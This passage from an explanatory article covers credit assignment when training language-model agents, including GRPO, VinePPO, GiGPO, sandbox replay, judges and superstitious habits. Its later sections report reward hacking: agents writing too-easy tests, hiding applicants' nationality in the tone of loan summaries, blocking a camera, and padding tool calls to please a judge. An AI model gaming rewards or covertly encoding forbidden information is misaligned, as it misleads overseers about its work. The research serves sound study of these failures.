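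The agents in these tests could see the state, so the results don't show how R-HCA would compare with a critic when important facts are hidden. Both would be harder to train in that case, because a critic would need a memory to predict the reward, and the hindsight network would need one whenever the effect of an action depended on something the agent could no longer see.

Hindsight networks also have to keep relearning as the agent's policy changes. If the agent starts taking the key 90% of the time instead of 50%, the probability that it took the key before an unrelated reward changes too, even though the environment is the same. The network therefore learns mostly from recent episodes, whereas a world model can also use old ones because the environment's rules don't depend on the policy. Meulemans and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by simulating episodes in a world model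 and using them to calculate each action's contribution. This would also work for yes-or-no choices, but the contributions would be only as accurate as the model, including its memory of anything hidden.

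## How is a final reward shared out when language models are trained as agents?

Language-model agents write commands and read the results. They often get a single score at the end, such as 1 if a repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers train them with averaging, critics, simulated alternatives and hindsight, which are also used for simpler agents. Which methods work depends largely on how much of the state the agent's text contains.

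### One answer or many turns

When a model writes a single answer, the text so far is nearly the whole state, so feeding that text back in returns the model to the same point.

An agent with tools sees only the text that its tools return. It cannot see the rest of a database it has queried, the files it has not opened, or the session data on a web page's server. Zhang therefore treats this case as a POMDP, in which each turn is one complete response from the model and the environment's reply.

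Agents' attempts are also much longer than answers to maths problems. Zhang reports that an answer to a school maths problem takes 200 to 800 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem 10,000 to 30,000 or more. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, with one score at the end of each. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, this kind of feedback becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

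An agent's actions also vary in importance. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin an attempt, while a clumsy output format may do no harm. When an action looks bad in hindsight, the agent may have chosen poorly, lacked a fact it couldn't have found out, or sensibly spent a turn looking for information that wasn't there. Zhang notes that most methods don't distinguish these cases, because they assign credit by outcome.

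### GRPO and uniform credit

Most of the newer methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It has no critic and works in four steps:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task.
2. A checker scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result is the attempt's advantage.
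4. Every token the model wrote in that attempt gets this advantage as its credit. Tokens with positive credit become more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix a bug, and two succeed. The average score is 0.5.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Score | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted a needed file by mistake, restored it, fixed the bug | 1 | +0.5 |
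| 2 | Found the bug and fixed it | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Fixed the bug, then broke another part of the program | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Edited the wrong file | 0 | −0.5 |

The mistaken deletion in attempt 1 gets the same credit as the repair, so the update makes both more likely. It also makes the correct repair in attempt 3 less likely. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would turn these figures into +1 and −1, but all tokens in an attempt still get the same credit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem for rewards that arrive only at the end and don't shrink with time. *TACO* (2026) describes the same two errors, rewarding mistakes and penalizing correct steps, for tool calls.

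As with other policy gradients, these errors cancel out over many groups. The baseline is the group's average score, which includes the attempt's own score. Including it shrinks the expected update by a quarter in a group of four but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger side effect, because it gives disproportionately large updates to tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails.

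If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome, as *ProCAP* (2026) points out. When the model solves a task 10% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups of four attempts and 43% of groups of eight.

It isn't clear how quickly the noise grows with the number of turns. Zhang roughly estimates that with 100 turns, the signal for each action is 100 times weaker relative to the noise than with one turn. But elsewhere in the same survey, Zhang writes that no universal multiplier exists, because the noise also depends on the baseline and how the actions vary together.

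### New continuations from intermediate points

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) gives each step of a written solution its own credit. It modifies PPO, which normally uses a learned critic to estimate the value of every intermediate point. *VinePPO* instead has the model write nine new continuations of the text so far at the start of each step, and averages their scores to estimate the value there. A step's credit is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it.

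For example, if two of nine continuations succeed when started before a step and eight of nine succeed when started after it, the step gets a credit of 6/9, or about +0.67. Every token in the step shares this credit. The model trains only on the original solution, and the continuations are used only to estimate values.

Nine continuations give a rough estimate of the chance of success. When the true chance is ½ at both points, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.24, so a single measurement can't reliably detect a step that changes the chance by 0.1. But the estimates are unbiased, so the errors average out during training.

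Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school and competition maths. Their method reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models on both sets of problems. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one. Even so, the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took, and the larger one in two thirds.

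They also examined why PPO's critic did worse. They estimated the true value of each step from 256 continuations, then tested whether the critic could pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text was less like its training data. The state was fully visible in these tests, so hidden information can't explain the critic's failure.

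### Why the same text is not the same state

Feeding the text back doesn't work for an agent whose actions have changed files or servers.

Suppose an agent finds at turn 20 that its tests fail because a server they need has stopped. It restarts the server, the tests pass, and it scores 1. To measure how much the restart contributed, a researcher feeds the text up to turn 20 back to the model and has it rerun the tests without restarting the server. But the server is still running from the original attempt, so the tests pass again.

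| How the researcher returns to turn 20 | Score after restarting | Score after only rerunning the tests | Credit for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds back the text, leaves the server running | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Also stops the server again | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The error can also make turn 20 look worse than it was. If the original attempt deleted a file after turn 20 that every solution needs, all the new continuations will fail, and the researcher will conclude that the task could no longer be solved from turn 20.

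Zhang states a condition under which such comparisons are sound. Write z for the full state just before an action, including files, databases, running programs and anything else that affects what happens next. The effect of action a compared with an alternative a′ is

Δ = E[R after a − R after a′ | the same z before both]

where R is the final score. The researcher must restore z before trying each action, and both actions must be possible there. The two branches must then continue under the same policy, time limit, scoring rule and rules for chance events. Under these conditions, the average difference between pairs of branches is an unbiased estimate of Δ.

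A snapshot of a virtual machine copies every file and running program, including those that neither the agent nor the researcher has looked at, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the hidden part of z contains. But a snapshot can't unsend an email or return a live website to its earlier state.

Using logs of past attempts instead of restoring an earlier state requires stronger assumptions, because a log that omits what the actor knew may not show whether an action helped or harmed. Even when the answer is only text, feeding that text back into the model doesn't exactly reproduce its internal state. Zhang cites a 2026 finding that this mismatch adds noise to credit estimates, and recommends measuring the noise by repeating branches that should be identical.

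### Comparing attempts that reach the same situation

Different attempts at a task sometimes reach the same state, so a training algorithm can compare the actions taken there without running anything again. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called GiGPO. It collects a group of attempts, as GRPO does, then finds each state that occurs more than once and compares the discounted returns that followed the different actions taken there. An action's total credit is its attempt's GRPO advantage plus its own advantage over the other actions from the same state.

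Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping site. One attempt clicks a wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. Another attempt clicks "next page" from the same results page and never finds the item. Suppose the right click comes two steps before the reward and the wrong click four steps before it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the state-level comparison gives:

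| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.90 | +0.33 |
| Wrong item | 0.81 | +0.24 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.57 |

The wrong click correctly ranks below the right one, but only because of discounting. It still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

The researchers tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These are the success rates for the version that divides by the standard deviation:

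| Model size | Task | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.5 billion | WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| 7 billion | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% |

The extra calculations took 0.54 seconds in a training round of about 363 seconds. That is about 0.15%, although the paper gives the figure as less than 0.002%.

GiGPO relies on situations recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, but *KnowGPO* (2026), a paper on search agents, notes that recurrence is rare in long searches, where each attempt retrieves different documents. When nothing recurs, GiGPO gives the same credit as GRPO. GiGPO also needs a rule for deciding when two situations are the same, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

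If the rule uses only what the agent sees, hidden state can remove the benefit. In the key-and-door example, the agent sees "step 5" at step 5 of every attempt, so the comparison includes all attempts. With γ = 1, each turn gets the same credit as the whole attempt, and the method adds nothing to GRPO. If the key were visible, the algorithm would compare only attempts in which the agent had it. All of these earn the reward, so the state-level credit for turning left or right would be zero.

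### Restoring the real environment

Software tasks often run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system that researchers can save and restore. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses saved sandboxes to meet most of Zhang's condition directly. Its method, CRR, picks up to four steps in each attempt, favouring those where the model was unsure and those that changed files. It restores the sandbox to each chosen step, has the model take a different action and lets it continue to the end. The original action's credit is the score of the original attempt minus the score of the new one. All other steps keep their GRPO credit.

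Because the new action always differs from the original, this credit isn't the same as the usual advantage. If the key-and-door agent took the key nine times out of ten, its advantage for taking the key would be 0.1, but CRR would give that action a credit of 1.

A model with 14 billion parameters solved 36.4% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified when trained with GRPO, and 41.7% when trained with CRR. Training with CRR took 321 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 188 for GRPO. With as much training time as CRR on the same hardware, GRPO reached only 36.7%.

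The new branches could also have helped simply by finding better solutions to train on. A test of this explanation used the same kind of branches, but replaced an original attempt whenever a branch scored higher. With equal computing time, this replacement method solved 34.4% of problems, compared with 36.2% for CRR and 33.3% for plain GRPO.

The advantage depends on restoration being reliable and using few resources. In a smaller test with one training run per setting, CRR solved 36.2% of problems when restoring and replaying used the normal amount of resources, 34.8% when they used twice as much, and 33.2% when they used four times as much. GRPO solved 33.4%. Li and colleagues had to remove unreliable tasks in advance. They ran each task's known solution three times and dropped the task if the test results differed, which excluded 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from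 another. They also froze the versions of software packages and replayed recorded responses from websites.

Even with a perfectly restored sandbox, one comparison is noisy. If two actions each lead to success half the time, the original and new scores will differ by luck in half of all comparisons. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise with TWICE, a method that changes one decision but reuses the random numbers that the model draws to choose tokens in all later turns. If the decision hardly matters, the two branches usually produce the same text and score, so its credit is 0. Reusing the random numbers cut the share of decisions with credit of the wrong sign from 21.7%, with independent branches, to 6.9%.

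This resembles rerunning the coin worlds with the same hidden coin, which would show whether the action mattered in that episode. It only works if everything outside the model is predictable. Surio and colleagues use a fixed collection of documents and an automatic checker, and suggest storing web results so that they don't change during a training step.

The table compares several methods on search agents that answer questions from seven test sets. Each score is the average percentage of correct answers. The last column counts all the tokens the model generated during training, including those in extra branches.

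| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Tokens compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 42.0 | 1.0× |
| GRPO with twice the tokens | 38.1 | 42.7 | 2.0× |
| GiGPO | 39.3 | 43.6 | 1.0× |
| CRR | 40.3 | 44.3 | 1.7× |
| VinePPO | 40.8 | 44.8 | 3.2× |
| TWICE | 42.7 | 46.5 | 1.7× |

VinePPO does well here, although it was designed for written answers. The document collection never changes, so feeding back the text nearly restores the full state.

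### Judges that read the attempt

If researchers can't restore the environment, they can have another model read the attempt and score each step. Such judges, also called process reward models, need no new branches. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a judge that scored software agents' steps against a list of criteria raised the share of solved problems from 36.4% to 39.1%. This method used 233 H100-hours, about 24% more than GRPO. Adding CRR to the judge raised the share to 44.9%.

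Some judges are critics trained for the task. Zhang describes AgentPRM, which trains its critic by TD learning because running new continuations from every step would take too much computation. Its developers report that it uses data eight times as efficiently as a judge trained on such continuations. Other judges are general-purpose models with written instructions. For tasks where no checker can determine whether the agent succeeded, *DRACO* (2026) writes a list of criteria for each attempt and has a fixed judge apply it.

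In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested a separate model as a judge of agents that edit film trailers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on four kinds of task. Agents trained with GRPO averaged more than 60 turns on the longest, Fine Cut, and 30 to 40 on the others. The judge scored each turn three times, and the researchers normalised the average score and added it to the GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.5. In one version they kept this weight throughout training, and in another they reduced it to zero partway through.

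| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| GRPO | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| GRPO and judge, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| GRPO and judge, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising late in training while the quality of the finished work fell. The agents kept inspecting images and calling tools, which the judge scored highly, and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. Reducing the weight prevented most of this and kept the early benefit, almost all of which was on Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, the version with the reduced weight averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for plain GRPO.

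Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because Fine Cut attempts contain more of a mixture of good and bad turns. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns on that task as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43% to 55% good and 9% to 12% bad on the other tasks. If so, uniform credit would be wrong for more of the turns in a Fine Cut attempt. The same judge guided the training, so its ratings don't independently confirm the explanation.

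Judges can also work in hindsight. Zhang describes HCAPO, a March 2026 method in which a language model reads a finished attempt and predicts how each turn might have gone differently. This takes much less work than running the alternatives, but the credit depends on how well the model predicts what the environment would have done. In the server example, a judge given only the text may not detect that the server had stopped. Zhang therefore classes such scores as proxies until someone has checked them against restored branches.

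One remedy is to give the judge information the agent lacks. SWEET-RL, another method in Zhang's survey, trains a critic that can see the reference answer. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead check whether a search found a document containing the correct answer. If it did but the agent's final answer is wrong, the final answer gets more of the blame than the search. They limit this correction to 10% of each token's advantage, so it can't override the final outcome.

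Finer credit isn't always better. *ProCredit* (2026) compares giving one amount of credit to a whole turn with spreading the same progress reward across the turn's tokens. On one measure of task completion, turn-level credit scored 8.3 points higher with a model of 4 billion parameters and 3.6 points higher with 9 billion, but the two methods did equally well with 35 billion. The token-level version had no extra information about individual tokens, so the comparison doesn't show what real token-level feedback could do.

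Zhao and colleagues also tried token-by-token feedback through on-policy distillation, with a copy of the original model as the teacher. The overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's, when the teacher was given reference answers, and 0.044 when it was given suggestions for each turn.

### How many methods address hidden state

Zhang examined the full text of 42 papers that propose ways to assign credit in language-model training. Ten of them (24%) include a mechanism that explicitly addresses partial observability. Nineteen address limits on replaying an attempt, and 32 address the difficulty of checking whether an intermediate step was right.

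These figures describe only the papers examined. Zhang had identified 56 papers with such methods and did not choose the 42 at random. Fifteen of the 42 concern models that write a single answer, where little is hidden. Of the other 27, at least 17 do not address partial observability, since only ten of the 42 papers do. Two researchers classified the papers independently and agreed on 88.5% of their judgements across six such questions.

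### Could uniform credit be enough at scale?

Uniform credit has an advantage when the state is hidden, because a policy gradient can be computed without knowing that state. If GRPO's rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, its errors are noise that more attempts will reduce, provided each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the environment. A judge that misses a hidden fact, or a comparison that treats two different states as the same, can be wrong in the same direction no matter how many attempts are made.

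GRPO also distinguishes between steps to some extent, even though it gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sullivan and Koller that, under mild assumptions, GRPO contains an implicit reward for intermediate steps. Suppose four attempts begin with the same tokens and three of them succeed, in a larger group with an average score of ½. The shared opening gets +½ three times and −½ once, or +¼ on average, which is how much better those four attempts did than the group average. This probably helps less in long tasks with tools, where attempts soon diverge.

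Zhao and colleagues also cite a September 2026 paper by Pu and colleagues, which argues that final scores can be enough for long tasks if the agent explores widely. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that finer credit can make training unstable, which may outweigh its benefits over a long run. The three shorter trailer-editing tasks fit this view, since even the better version of the judge added little to GRPO.

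But in direct tests, extra attempts have not made up for coarse credit. Li and colleagues extended GRPO from 24,000 attempts to 37,824, which raised its result by only 0.3 percentage points. CRR scored 5.3 points higher than the original GRPO run. When Surio and colleagues doubled the number of tokens for GRPO, its result rose by 0.7 points with each model size. GiGPO gained more without extra tokens.

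These increases are small compared with what "at scale" might mean. The two tests used models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and at most doubled the amount of experience. Both also compared GRPO with the researchers' own methods, on tasks chosen or prepared so that the environment would behave the same way each time. The tests don't show whether a hundred times as many attempts would close the gap, or how the methods would compare on live systems that nobody can restore to an earlier state.

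## How does the way reward is assigned shape an agent's behaviour?

A learning rule that can't trace a reward to the action that earned it must still credit something. REINFORCE credits every action before the reward, GRPO credits every token in an attempt, and a discount factor gives more credit to actions closer to the reward. Some credit therefore goes to actions that had no effect, and these can become habits.

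### Skinner's pigeons and their successors

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a feeder delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Most developed rituals. One turned in circles between deliveries, and another kept thrusting its head into a corner. Skinner thought each bird did more of whatever it had happened to be doing when the food came. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) describes how such a habit can reinforce itself, because the more a pigeon pecks, the more likely it is to be pecking when food arrives.

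John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment in 1971, watched the birds more closely and came to doubt his explanation. Most of the birds pecked just before food was due, but if chance coincidences with food had shaped their behaviour, each bird should have developed its own ritual. Pecking also replaced movements that food had followed more often early in training. Much of what Skinner saw may simply be how pigeons behave when they expect food.

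An artificial agent has no feeding instincts that could explain its behaviour. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) describes a game-playing agent that invested with a banker and then always waited for the payout in one spot, although the spot made no difference. The researchers assume that the agent had been standing there when an early payout arrived, but this is a guess.

The closest recent equivalent of Skinner's feeder is training a language model with rewards given by coin toss. *Spurious Rewards* reports that this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, by 21.4 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Before this training, the model already often reasoned in computer code without running it. Under rewards that had little to do with correctness, the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

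Rewards assigned by coin toss should have no such effect on average, because GRPO's credits are then symmetric around zero. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, a cap on how much one update can change a token's probability. With a cap of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so common behaviour can gain more. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by removing the cap. The model's answers became more varied without the cap and steadily less varied with it, so clipping seems to narrow behaviour. But accuracy often improved without the cap, so clipping can't fully explain the higher scores.

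Another possible reason, listed in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The question is still open.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards led to gains on newly generated arithmetic problems too, so leaked test questions can't explain all the gains. They trained an earlier and a later version of one model on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. But about nine tenths of the later version's average gain came from a single run, which rose from 13.5% to 80%.

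*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes a more controlled test with pairs of identical copies of a small model. Both copies had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a game where they chose A or B twice. One copy then had a 90% chance of a reward after "B, then A" and a 10% chance otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a penalty of 0.2 for starting with B.

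| Answer, out of 4,096 episodes | Rewards follow the answers | Rewards copied from the twin |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 4,039 | 634 |
| A, then A | 23 | 2,369 |

The copies whose rewards were unrelated to their answers mostly dropped the old habit and learned to avoid the penalty, which was the only thing their answers still controlled. The totals show no pigeon-like ritual, but they combine eight copies, so individual copies could have different quirks that don't show up in the totals.

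The link between answers and rewards also affected later learning. On a new task, the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers gained 4.02 points more than their twins, with an advantage in all eight pairs. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the twins, so the unrelated rewards had done little harm. The advantage reappeared in a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same answers, which suggests that it did not come from practising different answers.

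### Why habits should fade, and when they last

Suppose the key-and-door agent already takes the key every time, so every episode earns a reward of 1. With no baseline, whichever way it turns at step 5 becomes more likely next time. These changes cancel out on average, but a single agent's preference still drifts randomly. After N episodes with step size α, the logit for that turn has typically moved by about ½α√N.

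| Step size | Episodes | Typical change in the logit | Resulting preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 62% to 38% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 54% to 46% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 51% to 49% |

The step size times the number of episodes is the same in each row, so an agent would learn an action that really affected the reward about equally well in all three. The superstition, however, shrinks as the agent takes smaller steps over more episodes, so an agent that learns from a few episodes in large steps is the most likely to pick up a useless habit.

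A baseline of 1 would stop the wandering, because every update would then be zero. But it wouldn't undo a preference the agent already had. Averaging prevents a consistent push towards the idle turn but provides none away from it, so the agent can keep a habit that doesn't reduce its reward.

Habits can also last because the agent stops trying anything else. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes text puzzles in which a model has learned that a certain tool usually removes a certain obstacle. The researchers then changed the puzzles so that the usual tool never worked and another tool did. Over 400 training runs, the number of groups of attempts that included a success predicted whether the model learned to switch. The old habit lost the reward every time, but a model that never tries the other tool gets no evidence that the other tool works.

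Needless tool calls are a common example of a habit that the reward doesn't penalise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that agents that aren't rewarded for efficiency keep sending near-identical search queries without becoming more accurate. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the same kind of habit. They trained agents on 500 factual questions, which web search helps to answer, and 500 maths problems, which call for a Python interpreter. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like an entry in a web index. When the researchers later put the tag on school maths problems, the agents searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

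A needless search often leaves the final answer unchanged, so a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage it. The researchers then subtracted 0.5 for every tool call that a judge model considered unnecessary, and searches on the tagged problems fell to 0.2%.

More training episodes of the same kind would not have removed this habit, because the tag never appeared on a maths problem during training and the data therefore could not separate the effect of the tag from that of the question. The habit was sometimes harmful. When the cue was instead an instruction about answer format, accuracy on school maths was 81.6% with the cue and 93.4% without it.

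Yang and colleagues found no comparable effect when they added code-like tags to the maths problems. The agents had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at maths, so the researchers infer that agents form such habits with tools they have learned to use well. They tested only a few cues and two kinds of task, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Sometimes a reward favours a quirk nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped it spread. Skinner's explanation doesn't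 fit this case, because the reward did depend on the behaviour.

### How far back should reward reach?

Designers decide how far back a reward can reinforce actions when they set a discount factor, an episode length or the decay of an eligibility trace. If rewards in the key-and-door example reinforced only actions from the previous five steps, the agent would never learn to take the key. Extending the range solves this, but it also reinforces every other early action that raises the final score. Suppose the agent is rewarded when a camera registers the door as open, and it can fool the camera by covering the lens at step 3. If the reward reinforces actions as far back as step 3, the agent will learn to cover the lens.

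Getting a high reward through behaviour the designer wouldn't want is called reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent the kind that takes several steps. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to choose each action for the sake of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards don't count. An overseer who knows that doors need keys will approve of taking the key. Covering the lens earns nothing at step 3 unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise it as a trick.

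The researchers tested this in three environments built to tempt the agent:

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write good tests, then code that passes them | Write correct tests that are too easy |
| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary |
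| Blocks on a grid | Push one block into a hole | Block the camera's view, then push in two |

The first two tasks used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with two steps per episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received exactly the same rewards and differed only in how far back they credited those rewards. In the programming task, the ordinary agent earned more reward but wrote worse code, as measured by a separate set of tests. In the loan task, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. MONA scored about the maximum possible without using nationality, and the ordinary agent exceeded that maximum.

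To check that the ordinary agent was using nationality, the researchers changed only that detail in the applications. MONA's performance didn't change, but the ordinary agent's dropped sharply. It had hidden the applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

On the grid, the researchers varied the reach directly. The longer the reach, the more likely the agent was to block the camera. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer reach to do the task at all, but even with very noisy approval, it performed well in some settings without blocking the camera.

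The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used its result as the approval, the hack came back, because the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary. VinePPO's continuations would presumably also credit the first step of a hack, though they didn't test this.

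### What a short reach costs

In both language-model tasks, MONA earned less measured reward, but the reward it lost came from cheating. Where the final score is trustworthy, a lower score would mean worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder, and an overseer would hardly have approved it in advance. The researchers prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval perfectly reflects each action's long-term value under optimal play. If the approval reflects what an expert could achieve after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. They don't recommend the method for current systems, because developers can still catch most reward hacking by monitoring.

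The method doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that outputs the answers the tests expect. The evidence comes from two-step tasks and a small grid, so it doesn't show how well human approval would guide an agent through hundreds of steps. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, gave no clear result because ordinary training didn't produce the lasting collusion the researchers expected.

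### When short-sighted learners plan ahead anyway

Ignoring future rewards in the learning rule doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't see:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
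|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should ignore the later loss and defect, and agents trained with REINFORCE alone did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained without any weight on future rewards, but many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

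Control experiments identified two features of training that can cause this, one of which is an outer loop that evaluates learners over a longer period than they optimise for. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learner that added up rewards over several steps, cooperation appeared again, but it disappeared when the outer learner counted only one step.

The other feature is a correlation between an agent's current action and its previous one, which it cannot see. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation seems to go with better rewards. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop learned to cooperate for this reason in 10 of 30 runs. Those runs needed a specially chosen starting point, and without it the agents always learned to defect. The controls show that each feature can be enough by itself to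 produce cooperation. The researchers hypothesise that both operate in population-based training.

They also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed what readers liked and which readers came back. The recommender was meant only to predict clicks. With population-based training it became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the result shows that an outer loop can strengthen them, but not that real news sites work this way.

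One remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefits of its investments went to another learner. This largely worked in the game but not on the simulated news site. The same problem could arise without an automatic outer loop if a developer trains several short-sighted agents and keeps the one with the best long-term results. The developer is then also selecting for effects the learning rule was meant to ignore.

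### Does every learning signal favour the short term?

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski conjectures that no learning scheme rewards an agent for pursuing its goals over an unlimited future. Demski argues that learning to act always requires learned or built-in predictions, and that relying on predictions always brings some form of short-sightedness. Demski calls the post "slightly crazy" and doesn't claim that the conclusion is highly probable.

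The first step is weak because REINFORCE needs no predictor. The conjecture might still hold without that step, because REINFORCE uses nothing that happens after an episode ends, which also limits its time horizon. But a designer can make episodes as long as they like and need not discount the rewards. If any finite limit counts as short-sightedness, the conjecture is close to true by definition and is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave.

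Demski also offers evolution as a counterexample to the argument, because it needs no predictions, but suspects that evolution is short-sighted too, without working out in what sense. Krueger and colleagues' results neither confirm nor refute the conjecture, since their outer loops also had a limited view. The results do show that the learning rule alone doesn't determine how far ahead an agent's behaviour reaches.
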